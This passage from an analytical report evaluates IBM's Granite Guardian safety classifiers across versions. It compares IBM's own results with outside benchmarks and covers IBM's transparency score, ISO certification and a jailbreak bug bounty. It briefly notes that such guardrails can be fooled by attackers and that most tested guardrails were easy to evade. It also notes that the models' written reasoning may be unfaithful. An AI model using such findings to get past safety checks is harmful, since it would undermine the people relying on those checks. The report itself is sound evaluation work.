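Granite Guardian beat every rival on the three sets that share a source with its training data, but on only one of the others. It also lost on two further XSTest measures. Its wins on the shared-source sets don't prove that it had seen the answers. BeaverTails, for instance, pairs its prompts with responses from a model that IBM did not use. The rivals may also have had similar advantages, because the team didn't account for overlap with the rivals' training data either. Still, the other sets are a better guide to performance on unfamiliar text, and on those Granite Guardian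 and Llama Guard look about equal. Independent rankings came later, beginning with the one in IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*.

The team acknowledged several limits of the models. IBM trained and tested them only in English. They can behave unpredictably if a user departs from the template or an attacker tries to fool them. Custom definitions need testing before use. The models also have no information about who wrote a text or why. One of the team's examples of a harmful prompt is a question about how to find out a phone's PIN, which could come from a thief or from someone locked out of an old phone.

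### Later versions

IBM has since released several new versions. To make the 5B model in version 3.2, IBM Research repeatedly removed parts of a Granite Guardian model and retrained what was left on the same data, until about 30% of the parameters were gone. The smaller model is faster and cheaper to run. Version 3.3 let users choose whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The latest Granite Guardian is version 4.1, an 8B model from April 2026. It directly replaces 3.3, according to IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*. IBM released Granite 4.2 on August 25 (van Weelie, 2026, *IBM releases Granite 4.2*) and announced new language and speech models but no new Guardian.

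IBM Research's model card, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, compares the versions. The scores below are for the models without written reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on "Yes" cases and the accuracy on "No" cases, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Version | Harm (F1) | Groundedness (balanced accuracy) | Tool calls (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.709 | 0.64 |
| 3.2 5B | 0.78 | 0.665 | 0.61 |
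| 3.3 8B | 0.81 | 0.761 | 0.74 |
| 4.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.760 | 0.79 |

The smaller 5B model was almost as good as 3.1 at detecting harm but clearly worse on groundedness, so it suits a company that mainly wants to screen for abuse. Harm detection has hardly changed overall since 3.1. Version 4.1 improved on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts, and on OpenAI's moderation set, but did worse on Aegis and BeaverTails. Given the shared source of prompts, that may be a better result than it looks from the average.

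The tool-call check is for agents. In IBM's example, a user asks for the first 15 comments on a video, and Granite Guardian flags the agent's call because it uses the right tool but gives the video's number under a parameter name that the tool doesn't accept. The check covers calls that don't fit the tool or the request, which is only part of the danger Raghavan described at Notre Dame. If a user asks an agent to delete records they have no right to delete, a correctly written call would pass the check.

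Version 4.1 improved most at applying criteria that users write themselves. For example, a bank could check whether a prompt contains personal information, or whether a response keeps to three sentences. On a test with several such requirements per prompt, balanced accuracy rose from 0.458 in version 3.3, which is worse than guessing, to 0.844. Users still need to word criteria carefully, because the model answers "yes" when a text meets the criterion, and the guardrail library documented in *GraniteGuardian*, on Mozilla.ai's site, treats "yes" as a violation. If the bank gave the library the rule "the response has no more than three sentences", the library would reject responses that follow the rule.

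Written reasoning lets a reviewer see why the model might have flagged something. In the Warhol example, version 3.3 identified the wrong date and quoted the sentence with the right one. But reasoning takes longer, and it slightly lowered version 4.1's scores on harm and tool calls. IBM Research also warns that the reasoning may not be faithful, meaning the written reasons may not be what produced the verdict, so a bank should not treat them as a record of why it blocked a customer.

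### What is public

Anyone can download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with example code for running the models. The 2024 paper also contains the risk definitions, the instructions to annotators and many of the prompts used to generate synthetic data. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* contrasts the Granite family with "open" models whose developers release only the weights, and the contrast is fair for Granite Guardian.

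IBM describes its training data but does not point to a public copy of the annotators' labels or the synthetic examples. Outsiders can obtain HH-RLHF and the question-and-answer sets, so they could build a similar model but not the same one. They also can't tell which HH-RLHF prompts IBM trained on, so they can't determine how much the training and test data overlap.

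## What outsiders found about Granite Guardian and IBM's openness

IBM's own tests leave it unclear how well Granite Guardian handles unfamiliar text. Several outside groups tested the models in 2025 and 2026, each on different material and mostly on different versions. The models generally did well but did not always come first.

### GuardBench

The result that IBM advertises comes from GuardBench, a test from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) combines 40 datasets of safe and unsafe text, including new prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. The paper came out before IBM released Granite Guardian, but the 2025 leaderboard compares 15 models, six of them IBM's. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B came first with an average F1 of 86.4 out of 100, and all six IBM models finished in the top eight.

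| Model | Average F1 | English prompts | English responses | Prompts in the four other languages (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 85.5 | 90.4 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 84.8 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 83.8 |
| NVIDIA Aegis Defensive | 82.2 | 85.0 | 78.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.3 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
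| MD-Judge 0.1 | 74.3 | 86.1 | 85.9 | 68.5 |

The leaderboard score is the equally weighted average of six columns, five for prompts in different languages and one for English responses. IBM did not train Granite Guardian on four of the five prompt languages, but it scored only about five points lower outside English. IBM's researchers attributed this to the multilingual Granite model it is built on.

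This weighting lowers the rank of MD-Judge, a guardrail from OpenSafetyLab. It came eleventh overall but would come fifth on the two English columns alone, and on English responses it was only a third of a point behind the leader. A company whose customers all write in English should use those columns rather than the average.

Good scores in four big European languages also don't guarantee good scores in others. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, describes work at Mozilla.ai in which guardrails applied the same policy differently in English and Farsi. Pakzad does not say whether Granite Guardian was one of those guardrails.

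IBM made two claims about GuardBench that the leaderboard doesn't support. IBM Research wrote that pruning an 8B model to 5B made it 1.4 times faster "without any loss in accuracy". It did not say which 8B model it had pruned, but the 5B model's average of 84.8 is lower than those of both 8B models on the leaderboard. The loss is small, and many companies would accept it for the extra speed. IBM may have been referring to other tests, although its later model card shows a larger drop on groundedness.

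IBM Research also said GuardBench measures how well guardrails detect hallucinated content, but none of the six columns does. IBM still cites the ranking on the web page for Granite Guardian 4.1, which came out a year after the leaderboard.

Bassani and Sanchez also found that a general-purpose language model of similar size, with no special training, did about as well as the guardrails of the time. Granite Guardian was not among those guardrails, but a company could reasonably try its existing model as a filter before adding another one.

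The Joint Research Centre also found that most of the 15 guardrail models it tested were easy to evade (*On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, 2025).

### Newly written test material

Most of GuardBench's datasets were already public, so developers could have trained on them or on related text. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) largely avoided this problem by generating new material. The team collected more than 150 safety policies, including company conduct rules and the EU AI Act, and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 specific rules. Language models with few safety restrictions then wrote examples that broke each rule. The team also made harmless versions of these examples on the same subjects, so that a guardrail could not succeed by reacting to the topic alone. The dataset has more than 100,000 items.

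Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails, including Granite Guardian models with 3 billion and 5 billion parameters, sizes that match version 3.2. One of the two Granite models had the best F1 in seven of the 12 columns for different fields: finance, law, education, code, the EU AI Act and both columns for human resources. In finance, the 3B model caught 86% of the harmful items and had an F1 of 90.4.

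This is probably the best outside evidence for Granite Guardian, because the models had not seen the material and IBM sells mainly to businesses like these. The models did less well on social media, where the 3B model caught 82% to 87% of harmful items. Judging by its F1 scores, though, nearly four in ten of its flags there were false alarms. LLM Guard, which ran on GPT-4o, had the best F1 in all three social media columns. It may have had a slight advantage, since GPT-4o also helped write the rules.

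Examples written by a language model can be tidier than what real customers type. Two members of the team also work at Virtue AI, an AI security company, though none of the 19 guardrails was Virtue AI's.

### A comparison on 79,331 prompts

Granite Guardian's results were more ordinary in a paper from a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guardrails, including Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, on 79,331 English prompts, 55% of them unsafe. Granite Guardian came fifth on recall, fourth on F1 and second on accuracy (the share of all prompts classified correctly).

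| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard 4B | 0.840 | 0.688 | 0.756 | 0.704 | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 0.773 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.734 | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.738 | 0.729 | 0.734 | 0.707 | 33% |
| MD-Judge 7B | 0.709 | 0.732 | 0.720 | 0.699 | 31% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.688 | 0.768 | 0.726 | 0.716 | 25% |

The false positive rates follow from the published recall and precision. A chart of errors in the same paper implies a higher rate for Granite Guardian, about 36%.

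Granite Guardian's detection rate varied widely by type of harm. It caught 93% of prompts about suicide and self-harm and 90% of violent ones, but only 52% of threats and 54% of harassment. Threats were hard for every model, and the 14 guardrails caught 43% of them on average. But Qwen Guard caught 73%, so Granite Guardian could do better.

Harsh and colleagues ranked the models by recall, which doesn't count false alarms, because they considered a missed harm worse than a false alarm. That may be right for a crisis line, but it's doubtful for a bank. If 100 of a bank's 10,000 prompts are harmful, as in the earlier example, Qwen Guard would catch 84 of them and Granite Guardian 69 at the rates in the table. But Qwen Guard would also flag about 4,550 harmless prompts, compared with about 2,490 for Granite Guardian. The bank would catch 15 more harmful prompts with Qwen Guard but get about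 2,000 more false alarms.

The test material has more serious problems. About 85% of it comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text snippets labeled by an automatic toxicity scorer. Anything that scored above 0.5 counted as unsafe. A guardrail was marked wrong whenever its result differed from the scorer's, even if a person would have agreed with the guardrail. The score was also an average for the snippet and the text that followed it, but the study tested prompts only, so a guardrail may have been marked wrong because of text it wasn't given.

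Most of the threats came from this collection, so the low recall on threats partly reflects disagreement with the scorer. Every safe example came from it too, so the false positive rates describe only one kind of harmless text. Harsh and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that they had not tested responses or other languages. They also found that changing the cut-off for the toxicity score did not alter the order of the leading models.

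### Artificial Analysis and NVIDIA

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) compares the current version, Granite Guardian 4.1 8B, with other guardrails on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the competing guardrails. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published the exact instructions it gave each model, so anyone who suspects bias can repeat the test.

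ToxicChat supplied 5,083 prompts from real users, about 7% of them toxic. WildGuardTest supplied 1,699 prompts, some written by people and some by machines. XSTest's 450 prompts include harmless questions that contain alarming words, which test whether a guardrail blocks too much. The headline score gives the three datasets equal weight, so one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. The ToxicChat result is more useful than the headline score for a company that wants to know how a guardrail will handle ordinary traffic.

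Granite Guardian 4.1 takes its criterion from the user, so Artificial Analysis had to write one. It listed violence, fraud, hate, jailbreak attempts and other harms, and exempted educational, fictional and news content. Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard and some of NVIDIA's models used their built-in policies. Granite Guardian's scores therefore depend partly on how well Artificial Analysis wrote the criterion, and a company with a better one might get better results.

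Artificial Analysis presents the scores in interactive charts. It also timed each model, testing Granite Guardian both with and without written reasoning. The most useful chart for a buyer plots recall against the share of safe prompts that a model lets through. Artificial Analysis concluded that no single guardrail is best, because the right one depends on how much a miss or a false alarm harms the product.

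None of these comparisons measured groundedness, so they are little help to a company that wants to use Granite Guardian in a RAG system. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compared Red Hat's guardrails with decision models called Jev, but this was not an outside test, because IBM owns Red Hat.

### Why the rankings disagree

The choice of test material can change a ranking more than the choice of model. The first version of MD-Judge almost matched Granite Guardian on GuardBench's English responses, but its F1 was close to zero on most of Kang and colleagues' new material. The testers' setup may partly explain so large a gap. The order of Granite Guardian's own models also depended on the test. The 5B model beat the 3B model by three points on GuardBench, but the 3B model had the higher F1 in seven of Kang and colleagues' 12 columns.

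The ranking also depends on the metric. In the workshop paper, Qwen Guard ranked first on recall but fifth on accuracy. Granite Guardian was fifth on recall, but it raised fewer false alarms and so came second on accuracy.

Thresholds have a similar effect. Qwen Guard sorts text into safe, unsafe and controversial, and Harsh and colleagues counted controversial text as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard's recall would have fallen from 84% to 47% and its rank from first to tenth. A company can move Granite Guardian's threshold too. Differences between two guardrails at their default settings may mainly reflect how cautious their makers chose to be.

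A newer version is not always better. On Kang and colleagues' items about the EU AI Act, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 47.8 and Llama Guard 4 had 5.3. The outside results for Granite Guardian 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 are therefore weak evidence about 4.1. A company choosing a guardrail would learn more from a few hundred of its own prompts, labelled by its own staff, than from the rankings.

### IBM's transparency score

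IBM has a clearer lead in transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three editions. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, came second with 72. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had made many of the indicators stricter.

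Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the developer tested for them, and 36 cover its use after release. IBM earned all 34 points in the first group, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM was the only company to release code that lets others train and run its model, and the only one whose risk tests outsiders could reproduce. It also estimated that building its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million.

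The index scored Granite 3.3, IBM's general language model at the time, not Granite Guardian. IBM, like every other company in the index, missed a point for not adequately disclosing how much its training data overlaps with its test data. The same gap makes IBM's own results for Granite Guardian hard to interpret.

The score depends partly on how much effort a company puts into reporting. IBM and six other companies wrote their own reports, while the index team compiled reports for the remaining six, including Anthropic. Two people scored each indicator independently, and the companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, but IBM's lead over others in that group, such as Google and OpenAI, is too large to be explained by reporting effort alone.

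A company can also earn a point by explaining that it has nothing to disclose. One indicator covers the customer data a developer used in training. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, which contains IBM's answers, shows that IBM got this point by stating that it does not train Granite on prompts from its watsonx platform. That is useful for customers to know, but under the 2025 rules a developer can also get a point by saying that it lacks some information and naming who has it, which tells the public little.

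Transparency and open weights are separate things. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26, although both publish their weights, and it ranks Writer second with a closed model. IBM reports that Granite is a Class III model on the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, the lowest of three classes. The higher classes require more of the code and data. IBM describes its data unusually well, but it doesn't release everything needed to rebuild the model.

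A high transparency score also doesn't mean that a model is safe. Developers get credit for publishing risk tests whether the results are good or bad, so a dangerous model with honest documentation could score higher than a safe one with none.

### Certification and the bug bounty

In 2025, Granite became the first family of open language models to receive ISO 42001 certification, according to Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0*. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, including accountability, privacy and reliability. External auditors spent months examining IBM's development process.

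Soule and Bergmann, who both work for IBM, wrote that organisations can therefore build with Granite confidently "even in high-stakes contexts". The certificate doesn't justify that much confidence, because an audit of this kind can establish that IBM has procedures for finding and fixing faults but doesn't measure how often a model gives a harmful answer. IBM says the certificate covers the management system for the Granite language models, so a buyer of Granite Guardian should ask whether it applies to that product too.

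The bug bounty tests the models more directly. IBM and HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, offered up to $100,000 for finding flaws in Granite, including ways to jailbreak it. IBM said it would use the findings to generate new training data. Unlike open weights alone, a bounty gives people a reason to look for flaws and report them privately. How much it improves safety depends on what they find and how quickly IBM fixes it.

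### Who uses Granite Guardian

There is little evidence of real use. In 2025, IBM Research reported that the three Granite Guardian models at the top of GuardBench had nearly 36,000 downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mozilla.ai's guardrail library supports the models, which suggests that at least some outside developers want them. IBM also named EY and Lockheed Martin as early testers of Granite 4.0, which is the language model, not the guardrail.

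A download count can overstate or understate how much a model is used. One engineer may download a model ten times while setting up a server, and automated systems often download a new copy whenever they restart. But a bank may download it once and run it on millions of conversations, and the Hugging Face figure doesn't include customers who use it through watsonx. The count also can't show whether a company kept the guardrail on after trying it, where it set the threshold, or what happened to the messages the model flagged.

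IBM may not know either. It told the index team that it lacks information from the businesses that deploy its models about how much they use them and for what. Better evidence would have to come from those businesses. A bank, for example, could publish how many harmful prompts its guardrail caught and how many customers it wrongly blocked.
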